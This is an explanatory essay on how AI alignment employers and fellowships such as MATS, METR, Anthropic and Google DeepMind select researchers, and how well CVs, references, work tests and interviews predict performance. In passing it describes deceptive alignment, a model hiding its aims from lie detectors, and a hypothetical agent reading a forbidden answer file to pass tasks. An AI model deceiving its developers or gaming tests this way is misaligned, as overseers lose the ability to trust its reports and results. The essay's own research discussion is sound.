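A researcher can understand a risk and care about it but still choose her project badly. She might be able to explain clearly how a model could learn to behave well only while people are watching, and have taken a large pay cut to work on the problem. She might then spend a year raising a lie detector's accuracy on false statements about geography from 90% to 97%, without ever checking whether it catches the very different lies that a model hiding its aims would tell. A colleague who thinks the risk is exaggerated, and who took the job because he likes building tools, may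 well reduce it more by finding out which safety checks his team skips when it is busy and automating them.

A team that means well and understands the arguments can also make errors of judgement. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team selects people who take the risks from advanced AI seriously. In July 2026 it acknowledged that its focus on future systems had probably made it late to notice some valuable work on present ones.

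How much a gap in safety knowledge matters depends on the job. Ryan Kidd of MATS told Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that not knowing what deceptive alignment is could seriously hurt an applicant to some mentors, such as Ethan Perez and Buck Shlegeris. Deceptive alignment is when a model pretends to share its developers' aims during training. Kidd thought this gap probably mattered less for interpretability projects, unless they dealt with deception.

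People already working towards a safety career may have gaps too. After its interviews in late 2025, MATS recommended that researchers learn more about which threat models (accounts of how AI could cause harm) are plausible, which research agendas address them, and what assumptions each approach makes. The recommendation was written for organisations that train safety researchers.

### How employers look for motivation

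Google DeepMind's July 2026 hiring post defines mission alignment as believing that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity, and accepting a responsibility to do something about it. Team members still disagree about the details and the best plan. The team wants mission alignment because it thinks people who share a mission get more done together.

This criterion combines belief with motivation. An applicant who could explain the case for worrying about AI well but found it unconvincing would not be mission-aligned. The criterion also leaves out judgement about projects. Google DeepMind partly addresses this by describing its own approach, which favours producing evidence over advocacy and focuses on much more capable future systems. It wrote the description mainly to attract candidates who are broadly enthusiastic about working that way.

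Because the team finds mission alignment hard to judge from a CV, it asks applicants from other fields to explain in simple, blunt language why they are changing direction, and promises that a person will read the answer. An applicant who has spent four years on recommendation systems therefore has about a paragraph to show mission alignment that the rest of their application doesn't. Better writing could help an insincere applicant do better than a sincere one, though the team has a chance to correct the mistake in later interviews.

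The smaller organisations that BlueDot spoke to want applicants to explain, from their own perspective, why the work matters, and ideally to have made career choices that reflect this. A career choice is harder to fake than an explanation, especially if it cost the applicant money, but judging people by such choices favours those who could afford the risk. BlueDot also reports that safety organisations see its free 30-hour course as a strong signal of motivation. BlueDot has an obvious interest in this being true, and 30 hours is a small sacrifice for someone applying for a job that pays several hundred thousand dollars.

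Employers may not agree on what they are looking for. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* concerns generalist jobs rather than research. In the discussion it prompted, one of its authors said that worldviews are tricky to evaluate, and was unsure exactly what organisations look for when they want alignment in a candidate, or how an applicant could demonstrate it.

### The dispute over how MATS selects fellows

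The most detailed public argument on this question concerns MATS, whose selection process Kidd described on the podcast Into AI Safety in 2026 as a "chain of trust". About 30 expert advisers review the researchers who apply to be mentors, MATS chooses among them, and the mentors then choose the fellows, with help from MATS and indirect measures such as coding tests. Judgement about which research would reduce risk therefore comes mainly from the advisers and mentors. A fellow can do useful work for three months by relying on a mentor's judgement, but will eventually have to choose projects without a mentor.

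The argument began in November 2025 in the comments on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong wrote that the typical MATS fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts. He claimed that by the end of the programme about half could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd replied that this was wrong. Simon Lermen, a fellow in 2023 and 2025, then wrote a post asking why people disagreed so much about the fellows' quality.

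Lermen suspected that MATS selects too heavily for academic achievement, coding and machine learning experience. Both sides largely agree that it gives these heavy weight. Kidd wrote that more and more mentors care mainly about how well someone carries out research and much less about their knowledge of AI safety strategy, which he thought was good. The 2026 MATS scoring formula for experimental research is consistent with this, with 85% of the score coming from research skills and technical execution.

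Nobody in the dispute had good data on whether the process admits people who cannot explain the risk. Lermen had met fellows in 2025 who seemed never to have thought about the subject, so he thought Habryka was partly right. He also thought most fellows were very worried, though when someone asked how many, he put the share closer to 55% than 80%. His best evidence was an informal poll in which a significant minority of fellows seemed to have preordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's book on the danger. Preorders are a poor measure of understanding, because someone can know the arguments without buying the book, or buy it and never read it.

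Lermen proposed having applicants answer basic questions about the risk without using the internet or a language model. Giving such questions to current fellows would settle the factual dispute in an afternoon, even if the questions made a poor entrance test.

Kidd's evidence that fellows had improved did not measure their judgement about safety. He pointed out that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all risen, while the share of applicants accepted had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. Habryka replied that one would expect the acceptance rate to fall if a prestigious programme were attracting people who mainly want the credential. He also suspected that ratings had risen because MATS had recruited more mentors who wanted only machine learning skill. MATS could check this by comparing each mentor's ratings from different years.

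Even if fellows know less about the risk than they used to, the selection criteria may not be the cause. One commenter suggested that people who had been interested in AI safety for years applied to the early cohorts, leaving fewer to apply later. In that case, MATS could give more weight to understanding the risk and still find few additional applicants who understood it. To find out, MATS would need to compare the applicants it rejected with those it accepted.

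### Whether motivation decides what people do later

Lermen's side also assumed that people who don't care about the risk will eventually work on something else. One commenter argued that such a person would take the highest-paying job, which is unlikely to be building tools for alignment research. Another replied that people also work out of pride or curiosity. The first answered that someone could satisfy both more easily by making AI more powerful. On this view, a training programme has no authority over its fellows once they leave, so their motivation is its best means of influencing what they do.

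MATS had held a similar view in early 2023. It thought it would be a mistake to accept people who were not motivated by the risk, because the programme might speed up their contributions to AI capabilities and they might take places from people who were motivated. It estimated that one extra safety researcher was worth five to ten extra capabilities researchers. A later estimate from within MATS was nearer 100. By either estimate, displacing one safety researcher does much more harm than training one extra capabilities researcher.

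By MATS's own count, alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by eight to one. Suppose Habryka's claim were true of all these alumni, so that half had never understood the risk, and that everyone in capabilities jobs came from that half. About 22% of that half would then be in capabilities jobs and 78% in safety jobs. So fellows who cannot explain the risk do not usually take capabilities jobs, at least in the short run. This is less reassuring to someone who thinks, as Habryka does, that much of the safety work at large AI companies achieves little. A better test would record applicants' views before they start and follow their careers for several years.

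Motivation probably matters more in some jobs than in others. In a separate discussion of safety teams at labs, a commenter noted that companies already have a commercial reason to stop their models from helping someone commit bioterrorism. An engineer who follows the company's incentives will do useful work on that problem. The same engineer may do much less good on a problem the company would prefer to ignore, where improving safety requires looking for changes that managers won't resist.

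One MATS mentor said he was not very convinced by concern about risk as a criterion for choosing technical researchers, and preferred people who want to understand very deeply how intelligence works. He had found most of the projects at a recent MATS poster session rather shallow, and for his latest cohort he chose people who would be happy to sit and think without producing much. Habryka replied that he had been thinking of whom he would hire at Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, where he would want people to support its mission. He felt much less strongly about the field as a whole.

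### Whether the field needs ideas or people to carry them out

A defender of the current selection process argued that most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can execute, so the field mainly needs people who can run experiments. One critic said this was nothing new, since a well-known researcher had published a long list of project ideas more than three years earlier. Another thought good ideas were scarce, because hardly any existing ones seemed likely to solve alignment. The defender replied that by "good" he meant the best available combinations of usefulness and feasibility. He thought lots of incremental progress might be enough, though he did not expect anyone to solve alignment outright.

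This part of the disagreement is therefore about whether incremental projects will be enough, not about how many ideas senior researchers have. A survey of mentors could not settle that, though it could show how many projects they have waiting. Independent experts could rate a sample of those projects without knowing who proposed each one.

Judgement would still matter if the field were short of people to run experiments. If most mentors have similar beliefs, they will propose similar projects, and a fellow who understands the arguments might notice something they have all missed. One critic recalled that between a third and a half of the projects in an earlier MATS cohort were in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. He thought the field would now be meaningfully worse off if strong engineers had kept going into that area without being able to assess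 how useful it was. He credited MATS with later shifting away from it.

The defender's next premise was that alignment research has become technically harder, because researchers have to work with complicated training systems to keep up with advances in AI. The critic agreed that this was true of some good alignment research but thought it was far from true of most. A fairly easy test would be for experts to choose the most valuable alignment papers of the past two years and for engineers to judge how much skill each one required. The answer may have changed since November 2025, because coding agents now do much more of the technical work.

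Lermen had gone further than most of his supporters, guessing that someone with a deep understanding of AI safety but no technical skill is more valuable than a skilled person with no understanding of it. The defender replied that someone with no technical skill would be an armchair theorist with nothing to keep their opinions realistic. Employers rarely face this choice, since an applicant with no technical skill is unlikely to reach an interview for a research job. More often, they must decide how much skill to give up for a somewhat better understanding of safety.

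The two sides came closest to agreeing on whether people who aren't worried about AI risk can build useful tools. The defender thought they could, and that organisations could hire contractors for such work. The critic accepted that people can do great alignment research without believing in the risk, but he thought it would be bad if fellows did good research at MATS and then went to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The defender came to agree that mentors might think too much about finishing the current project, and that MATS could correct for this by also selecting people likely to reduce risk over their whole careers.

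He thought this would mean giving up little technical skill because MATS gets 100 times as many applications as it can accept. The real ratio is much lower, with about 17 applications per offer in summer 2026 and about six per offer left after the early cuts. Even so, if three of a mentor's six technically strong candidates for a place also understand the risk and want to reduce it, the mentor gives up little by choosing among those three. If only one does, the mentor may have to turn down much better engineers.

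### Average quality and outstanding people

One commenter suggested how Kidd and Habryka could both be right. Early fellows, whom MATS chose more for their interest in an obscure field, may have been slightly worse on average than recent fellows chosen for coding skill, but also more varied. The early cohorts could then have produced more outstanding people and had more impact overall. The commenter described this as about 80% armchair reasoning and 20% observation.

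An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose fellows' abilities follow a bell curve, and that someone needs a score of 90 to change the direction of the field. An early cohort of 30 has an average of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20. A recent cohort of 100 has an average of 55 and a standard deviation of 10. About 2.3% of fellows in cohorts like the early one would score above 90, so about half of those cohorts would include at least one such person. For cohorts like the recent one, the figure would be about 0.02%, and fewer than one cohort in 40 would include such a person. A slightly wider spread in the recent cohort would make the difference much smaller.

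Lermen's impressions fit the conjecture. He remembered a few people from his 2023 cohort who had impressed him a lot, but more who were very incompetent. Kidd's account fits it less well. He thought the proportion of fellows with a strong talent for creating new agendas had fallen, but their number had generally risen as the programme grew. MATS could test the conjecture by asking experts to name the most important work by its alumni and counting how much came from each cohort, though recent fellows have had less time to produce important work.

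The right hiring policy depends on the job. A lab that needs 20 people to run experiments should probably focus on the average quality of its hires and avoid bad ones. An organisation that wants one person to start a new line of research might reasonably take a chance on someone with an uneven record and unusually good ideas about the problem.

### Whether people can learn this on the job

A strong machine learning record would be less misleading if employers could easily teach newcomers the rest. Kidd believed most of the technical mentors Habryka admired cared mainly about research ability, and thought people could learn strategy and research taste at work. Habryka agreed that people often could learn these at work, but was very pessimistic about recruiting people who did not seem to care deeply about the risk.

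MATS has found strategy hard to teach to people who are busy with experiments. Kidd wrote that its strategy reading groups and workshops had generally attracted less interest than its seminars. Lermen recalled that fellows had to take an online AI safety course before the 2023 programme but not before the 2025 one. He doubted that a short course would do much for someone who had not already thought seriously about AI. An employer may have more success, because it has more time than a fellowship and can put a newcomer next to people who discuss these questions every day.

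### How such hires have turned out

Alignment employers seem to have published almost nothing about how individual hires with strong machine learning records performed. Most of what they say is about applicants. The manager of 80,000 Hours' job board wrote that applicants often have great credentials but don't quite fit the jobs, many of which need a particular set of skills and a lot of background knowledge.

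Reports of bad hires are second-hand. According to one forum discussion, a few hiring managers, citing individual bad experiences, had become very wary of senior people from outside effective altruism and the rationalist community, two movements where many people took AI risk seriously early. One participant thought this was unfair, while another defended managers who had tried to be open-minded and learned from the results. Nobody specified how many hires had gone wrong or what the jobs were. Managers may also generalise from an outsider's failure but dismiss an insider's as bad luck.

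Mentors' assessments of MATS fellows give a rough idea of how often people who can publish lack something else that safety teams want. After the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors judged that 77% of the fellows they assessed could produce a paper for a top conference but only 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team, according to a summary of MATS's retrospective. By their estimate, at least 36% could therefore produce such a paper but not get an offer. Some of these fellows may have lacked judgement about safety, while others may have been too slow at coding or faced too few vacancies. The fellows named their publication records and a lack of funding as the biggest remaining obstacles to a career in AI safety.

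## What employers test directly, and whom they ask

When alignment employers doubt what an applicant's record shows, they give the applicant some of the work to do or ask someone who has already seen the applicant do it. Some trust the results more than anything on a CV.

### Why employers rely on people they know

The fullest account of how employers use references comes from 23 interviews that MATS Research held in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman conducted them all and wrote up the results. He spoke mostly to founders, team leads, programme leads and hiring managers, at organisations including labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and most interviews were about technical work.

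Technical organisations told Teichman that they were short of senior people who could supervise others. An organisation might have the money to hire junior researchers but nobody with time to check their experiments. In January 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS told Cognitive Revolution that some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that he believed one person in Anthropic's Alignment Science team had 18. Meeting 18 people for an hour each would take almost half of a 40-hour week.

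Employers in this position want people who need little supervision, and they feel they must avoid mistakes. This is why Teichman's interviewees put so much weight on having worked with an applicant, or on a strong endorsement from a colleague they trust. Someone who has worked on a project with an applicant for three months knows how she reacts when an experiment fails, whether she finds her own errors and how often she needs help. Employers can learn almost none of this from a paper and only a little from a few hours of interviews.

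The interviewees gave little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They wanted referees whose standards they knew. If a safety researcher has recommended four people to a hiring manager, who hired two of them, the manager has some idea what that researcher means by "very good". A computer vision professor may be just as honest, but a manager who has never met any of the professor's students can't tell how good a student has to be for the professor to call them "brilliant".

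Teichman described his report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. He did not count how many interviewees held each view, so it is unclear whether labs and small nonprofits rely on references equally. In the same report, MATS argued that fellowships like its own are crucial to hiring, and asked for donations.

MATS's application data give some separate support. Applicants for its summer 2026 fellowship could name up to two referees, and *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* sorts these referees into eight types, such as people at AI companies and academics in machine learning. According to MATS's summary of its selection analyses (2026), referees at AI safety organisations were the type most strongly associated with an applicant being ranked by a mentor.

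MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* examined whether fellows with safety referees also performed better, using the one earlier cohort with the necessary data. They performed modestly better, but other parts of their applications accounted for most of the difference. The sample was small, but if the result holds, a safety referee helps an applicant get chosen more than it indicates research ability, and the system favours people already in the network.

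Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave connections less importance in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023). He applied to several safety organisations in 2022, while doing a PhD in machine learning, and reached the final stages without getting an offer. He then ran 70 to 100 interviews for Apollo in under a year. He concluded that hiring was fairly meritocratic and that connections help a bit but cannot replace skill, partly because he often knew the person who had beaten him and thought them clearly a better fit. This supports the employers' judgement, but it also suggests that the jobs were going to a fairly small circle.

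A machine learning researcher from outside that circle needs to work with someone in it, but can sometimes do so without a job or fellowship. In July 2026, Google DeepMind encouraged members of its AGI Safety and Alignment Team to advise outside projects, and said the team often has research ideas that do not require access to a lab. Someone who carries out one of these ideas well has a referee whom other safety teams know.

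The referees an applicant already has can also become more useful. MATS sends referees a form with its own questions instead of asking for letters. A former manager who can describe how the applicant found a fault in a training run will have more to write on it than a famous professor who barely remembers her.

### Neel Nanda's research task

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and also mentors MATS fellows. He chooses them mainly by having applicants do research, because he wants the most promising people rather than those who look best on paper.

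For the round that closed on 29 August 2025, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They could take up to two more hours to write a summary. He wanted them to state a hypothesis, gather evidence for and against it, and explain what they had learned. He looked for a well-chosen problem, technical skill, scepticism and clear writing, and said his ideal application would teach him something new. Applicants could submit work they had already done, but he held it to a higher standard.

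Nanda planned to admit about 32 people to a five-week online phase with a stipend. For the first three weeks they would work part time, reading, attending talks and doing projects of a few days with one another. They would then spend two weeks full time on a research sprint in pairs. He would choose about eight of the 32, largely on the sprint, for 12 weeks of research in person. Each pair would write a paper and meet him for an hour and a half a week. The next round, for summer 2026, had the same stages and numbers, according to Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*

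Unlike a CV, the task shows how an applicant chooses a question and, with only 12 hours, decides whether an odd result is worth pursuing. Suppose someone finds a pattern inside a model that seems to appear whenever the model lies. A good applicant might spend the next two hours checking whether it also appears when the model is unsure, and report that it does. The write-up would be excellent evidence of judgement even though the hypothesis failed.

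By August 2025, Nanda had taken 33 fellows in his four most recent cohorts:

| Background | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Machine learning PhD student or recent graduate | 9 |
| Undergraduate | 7 |
| Former software engineer | 5 |
| Independent researcher | 3 |
| Machine learning master's student | 3 |
| Quantitative trader | 2 |
| Machine learning postdoc | 1 |
| Neuroscience postdoc | 1 |
| Physics PhD student | 1 |
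| Former entrepreneur | 1 |

Only 12 of the 33 were PhD students, recent PhD graduates or postdocs. Nanda also reported that five of his eight fellows in one 2025 cohort had started with minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability. By halfway through the programme, some of them had helped explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. The five may still have had other machine learning experience, and some of his earlier fellows had arrived with several good interpretability papers.

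Nanda's process also advances people whom a CV screen would reject. In *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, MATS applied its usual score, based on application materials, to a group who came through his separate process for summer 2026. They scored clearly below the level at which MATS was rejecting other applicants. The group was small, and MATS noted that whether its score had missed talented people depends on what Nanda was looking for.

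Long tasks favour people with free time. Nanda does not count general learning towards the 12 hours, so a student who is free in August can study interpretability for three weeks before starting. An engineer with a job and two children may have to fit both the learning and the task into her evenings. If admitted, she will need two weeks' leave for the sprint, and will have only about a one in four chance of going further. The online events are between 5pm and 8pm British time, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia.

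The sprint can give applicants a referee as well as a piece of work, even if they don't reach the final eight. In the same 2025 cohort, five such applicants found other MATS mentors through the online phase, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow who now works for Nanda at Google DeepMind, planned to interview people from the sprint for his own group in summer 2026.

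Kidd said that tasks like Nanda's are MATS's favourite way to assess applicants, because they come closest to the actual research. Other mentors find them harder to administer and rely more on CVs and coding tests. Anyone can still spend 12 hours on a problem and publish the result without a mentor's permission.

A longer project is better still. Hobbhahn compared two imaginary applicants for an interpretability job who had similar education and equally interesting ideas, but one had also spent three months on an interpretability project and published the code. He thought the project made a huge difference, despite being short compared with about five years of education, because it let the employer see the applicant's skill and persistence and be fairly confident that they liked the work. He added that such projects are much harder to do alone than with a mentor or collaborators.

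### METR's paid tests and two-day trial

METR is more open than most employers about relying on tests. In its March 2026 research posting, METR told applicants that it judged them "primarily through work tests". It usually held an in-person trial too, but could be flexible about that. According to its careers page in late 2026, METR pays for both the tests and the trial, subject to visa and other restrictions, and covers travel and accommodation.

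Paying applicants for the trial removes one reason people with little money might drop out. But someone with a full-time job still has to take leave to do it, perhaps without being able to tell their manager why.

In the March posting, METR wanted people who reliably notice subtle weaknesses in a method and who can turn a confusing question into a useful result, qualities that are hard to see in a CV. A test of this might give applicants data in which an AI agent appears to complete most of a set of eight-hour programming tasks, and ask them to interpret it. Two applicants with the same degree and the same number of papers might respond differently. One might draw a neat graph of the success rate, while the other might read the agent's logs and discover that it had found the answers in a file it was not supposed to open.

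A trial lets the employer see things a solitary test cannot show, such as whether the applicant asks for help at a sensible moment or takes correction well. The applicant also learns what the team is like. But two days is short, and someone who is shy in a new office may need longer to start disagreeing with people.

Some tests are much less informative than they look. For several cohorts, MATS gave many applicants a programming test from the company CodeSignal. A randomly chosen accepted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. But MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, which covers three cohorts, found almost no relationship between the scores and mentors' later ratings of the fellows' work. This may be partly because people with low scores seldom got in, and those who did probably had other strengths. MATS's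 summary still recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

METR's tests are meant to resemble the job more closely than this kind of programming test does, so the result does not apply directly to them. METR appears not to have published a comparison between its test scores and how its staff later performed.

An outsider can prepare for work tests by doing similar work. For instance, a machine learning researcher could take a published evaluation of an AI agent, rerun part of it, and write two pages on what the score doesn't measure. A good write-up also gives employers something to read before they decide whether to send a test.

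### Interviews with and without AI

Google DeepMind's safety team relies more on interviews. The first interview is short and contains no "leetcode", the programming puzzles that many technology companies use and applicants often practise for months. In the later engineering interviews, candidates can use coding agents as much as they like, and the team expects most of those who don't to fail.

These interviews test what someone can build with the tools they would use at work, which a CV rarely shows. The team can see how a candidate divides a task and whether they notice when the agent has misunderstood it.

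An agent's help also makes it harder to tell how much the result reflects the candidate's skill. Two candidates may finish with equally good programs even though one rejected three bad designs and the other accepted the first thing the agent wrote. An interviewer can ask them why the program works as it does, but someone marking a take-home test sees only the program unless the employer also asks for the logs or arranges a conversation afterwards.

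Employers and fellowships have set conflicting rules on applicants' use of AI. Nanda strongly recommended using language models for his research task, but warned that he would reject write-ups that read like careless AI output. MATS banned them from every part of its summer 2026 application unless a particular test or form allowed them. About 394 applicants took an optional test of research taste that year, and MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* lists "Cheated" as a possible result, for people who misused AI tools. MATS also found that applicants seemed to be penalised for text that a detector attributed to AI, and recommended a more explicit policy.

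An applicant therefore has to check the rules each time and be able to work with and without AI. In January 2026, Kidd advised staying able to write code without it, "at least for the time being".

Interviewers also talk to applicants about research, as Yong and Joseph describe in a 2026 guide to safety interviews. Yong is a machine learning researcher who held an Astra fellowship, and Joseph is a programme manager at Constellation, the nonprofit that runs the fellowship. An interviewer may ask how the applicant would design a test for deceptive alignment. The question may not have a correct answer. The interviewer wants to see how the applicant breaks up the problem, which experiment they would run first and what they admit they don't know.

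Interviewers also ask about the applicant's past work, such as what they would do differently or which experiment they would run next. They may argue with the applicant's ideas too. Yong and Joseph think interviewers often do this to test whether the applicant can tell a good objection from a bad one, and change their mind only for the good one.

Many people with strong records from other fields probably fail here. In 2022 Hobbhahn had read widely about AI safety and was doing a machine learning PhD, but in one final interview he could not answer some detailed questions about the alignment problem, and he knew straight afterwards that he would be rejected. The questions made him think harder about the subject, which led him to change his research plans.

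Hobbhahn came to believe that interviews reveal more than he had expected, because it is hard to fake being a good machine learning engineer for 60 minutes. Research taste may be easier to fake. Yong and Joseph warn that a team may be judging how well an applicant's interests match its own, and they recommend reading the team's recent work. An applicant who does this can repeat the team's views back to it, while an outsider with a better but unfamiliar idea may seem to have poor taste.

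People inside the network have an advantage here too. Yong and Joseph say that the research managers who support fellows often know how particular organisations conduct interviews. They suggest that others ask the recruiter how to prepare and ask someone at the organisation for 15 minutes of their time. They think anyone already offered an interview has a reasonable chance of a reply, because they have passed the hardest screen. Outsiders can also practise by defending one of their own papers to a colleague and explaining what experiment they would run next.

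### Fellowships as a long trial

A fellowship serves as both a test and a reference, because someone employers trust watches the fellow work for months. Sometimes that person works for the employer, as in the Anthropic Fellows Program, where the company's researchers propose projects and supervise the fellows for four months.

In January 2026, Anthropic advertised for fellows with a strong technical background in a subject such as computer science, mathematics, physics or cybersecurity. They had to be fluent in Python and available full time. Anthropic also looked for people who were motivated by reducing catastrophic risks and could implement ideas quickly, but it listed machine learning research experience only as something that strong candidates might have. By November, it was telling applicants that they did not need a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers, and that it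 cared much more about their ability to do research.

Although the programme is open to newcomers, it checks applicants' references at the first stage, before technical assessments, interviews and a discussion of research.

Anthropic's figures on what happened to earlier fellows have changed over the year:

| Date of page | Hired by Anthropic | Published research |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Over 40% received a full-time offer | Over 80% produced papers |
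| July 2026 | 25–50% received a full-time offer | Over 80% produced papers, in one earlier cohort |
| November 2026 | Over 35% joined to work on safety | Over 65% published work |

The rows do not show a clear decline in hiring. Some fellows turn down offers, so the share who joined should be lower than the share who received an offer. In July, Anthropic (2026) gave a range without saying which cohorts were at each end. The early percentages may also be based on few people. Anthropic planned for 10 to 15 fellows when it announced the pilot, so one offer would have changed the figure by 7 to 10 percentage points. By November, more than 200 people had taken part.

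A rate above 35% is very high for any route into a frontier lab, but Kidd thought the programme had accepted only about 2% of applicants. At those rates, 1,000 applications would lead to 20 fellowships and about seven jobs at Anthropic. Some of those seven people would probably have found a safety job without the programme.

MATS fellows can also become known to several employers at once. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, among others, share a single application for summer fellows. At the start of the programme, Anthropic runs a session where dozens of researchers from these and other organisations propose projects. MATS says fellows in this group often go on to work at one of the three. By late 2026, MATS reported that 75% of participants from before that year were working in AI alignment, transparency or security.

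Kidd said fellows leave with a finished piece of research, a senior researcher's reference and the credibility of having passed a demanding selection. In his view, people now need impressive work and a reference from someone trusted to get hired, as well as enough technical skill.

Some of Teichman's interviewees were less satisfied, saying that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. A mentor may also have contributed a lot to a fellow's paper. Nanda sees his main role as lending fellows his research taste while they develop their own. An employer cannot tell from the paper which decisions the fellow could have made alone.

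A fellow who stays longer gives employers better evidence. About 75% of MATS fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months (MATS, 2026). MATS bases the decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review. It expects fellows to work with much more autonomy during the extension, so a project from month nine should be better evidence of independence than one from month two. In January 2026, MATS was considering a residency of one to two years for senior researchers.

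Other interviewees wanted trials of only four weeks, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. The two requests are compatible because short and long trials test different abilities. Four weeks may be enough to tell whether an iterator can run experiments in a particular team's code, but it is too short to tell whether someone can develop an agenda.

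The interviewees also suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, with separate judgements of research taste, speed, communication and independence. The separate scores might add little. MATS mentors already rate fellows on four qualities, and a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in their answers. Good researchers may tend to be good at everything, or mentors may give high marks throughout to fellows they like. An employer would learn more from an account of a time the fellow disagreed with the mentor and turned out to be right.

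Not everyone can take several months away from a job. Anthropic paid fellows $3,850 a week in 2026, but did not sponsor visas and required permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. MATS pays less, with a stipend of $19,200 for its winter 2027 programme, but provides free housing and food and will arrange an American visa. It normally expects 40 hours a week, though for its summer 2026 programme it would accept 20 from exceptionally strong candidates with other commitments. Those who needed an American visa could work part time only remotely or from Britain.

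## Whether these records predict good research

Employers could settle much of the disagreement about degrees, papers and jobs by checking which applicants later did good alignment research. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing alignment researchers' application records with their later work. The closest evidence comes from the MATS fellowship and covers only accepted applicants.

Ryan Kidd told Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that fellows who arrive with research experience "do so much better on average" than those with less. He suggested that many people should stay in academia through a PhD. Several hundred fellows have passed through the programme, so his impression deserves some weight. But he gave no figures and did not say whether "better" meant higher ratings from mentors, more papers or a job afterwards.

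Experience could predict what people produce during the fellowship much better than what they produce five years later, because a fellow who has already written two papers knows how to plan a project, and three months gives a beginner little time to catch up. If Kidd was thinking of jobs, the comparison is partly circular, because employers may have hired the experienced fellows for their experience.

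MATS could explain 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings from fellows' applications, which is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.6. Some of this could be chance. Among 60 fellows, five features unrelated to performance would on average appear to explain about 8% of the variation, unless the analyst corrected for this. The figures also cover several features together, so they do not isolate the predictive value of a degree or a paper.

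### Interviews, work tests and years of experience

Psychologists have studied hiring in other occupations for decades. They usually report a measure's predictive validity, which is the correlation between people's results on it before hiring and their later job performance. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) summarised their 2022 validity estimates, which revised a widely cited set from 1998.

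The last column below, calculated from the new estimates, shows the chance that the higher scorer of two random applicants would also be better at the job. The calculation assumes that scores and performance follow bell curves.

| Measure | 1998 estimate | New estimate | Chance that the higher scorer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
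| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, the employer asks everyone the same job-related questions and scores the answers by a fixed scheme. Alignment employers call a work sample a work test. Both methods predict performance much better than years of experience, though neither is close to decisive alone. Employers can predict performance better by combining measures. Sackett and colleagues calculated that six measures together, including a structured interview and tests of reasoning and integrity, would have a correlation of 0.61 with job performance.

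The validity of structured interviews varied widely, from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings, so a poor one may be no better than an unstructured conversation. Work samples varied less, and the bottom of their range was 0.21. An employer who mainly wants to avoid a useless test might therefore prefer a work sample, despite its lower average validity.

These estimates combine data from many occupations, and probably few of the workers were researchers. The ranking of the measures probably applies to alignment better than the exact numbers do. The top-ranked measures are based on applicants doing something close to the job or describing when they have done it, and there is no obvious reason this would work in other occupations but not in alignment research.

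The new estimates are lower partly because they correct less for range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when only people with high scores on the measure are observed. Sackett and colleagues found that earlier reviewers had taken large corrections from studies of applicants and applied them to studies of existing staff, where the right correction is usually small. Oh, Le and Roth replied that it can be substantial there too. Sackett and colleagues agree that this can happen if an employer hired no more than a tenth of applicants, using a criterion closely correlated with the measure under study. They think such cases are rare in the research they reviewed, but some alignment employers may fit this description quite well.

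Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019) combined 81 samples in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* and found a correlation of 0.06 between experience before hiring and later job performance. Experience had a correlation of 0.11 with performance in training and zero with whether people left. When they counted only relevant experience, the correlation with job performance was still only 0.07.

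The researchers suggested on LSE's business blog that most measures of experience count how long someone held a job, not how well they did it. Older studies had found a moderate relationship between experience and job performance, but they typically counted time in the current job, which an employer cannot observe before hiring.

This weakens the case for minimums such as the three years required in Google DeepMind's 2026 advertisement, although a minimum may still exclude people who could not do the work at all. The case for using papers and code is much less affected, because an employer can read them and judge their quality.

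It also doesn't contradict Kidd, because some research experience may be far better than none even if a sixth year adds little. Van Iddekinge and colleagues also found, from a small number of studies, that experience predicts performance somewhat better when people first start a new job, and a three-month fellowship falls entirely within that period.

### Whether success in research lasts

Papers are useful evidence only if people who did good research tend to do it again. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues examined this in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), which covered 2,887 physicists who had each published for at least 20 years. They measured a paper's impact by its citations after ten years.

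A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be any paper in the sequence, from the first to the last. However, some physicists' papers did consistently better than others'. Sinatra and colleagues described both facts with a simple model:

Citations after ten years = Q × p

Q is a fixed number for each scientist, and p is the luck of each project, which has the same distribution for everyone. Q appeared to be stable. For 95% of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers, Q differed between the first and second halves of their papers by no more than chance could explain.

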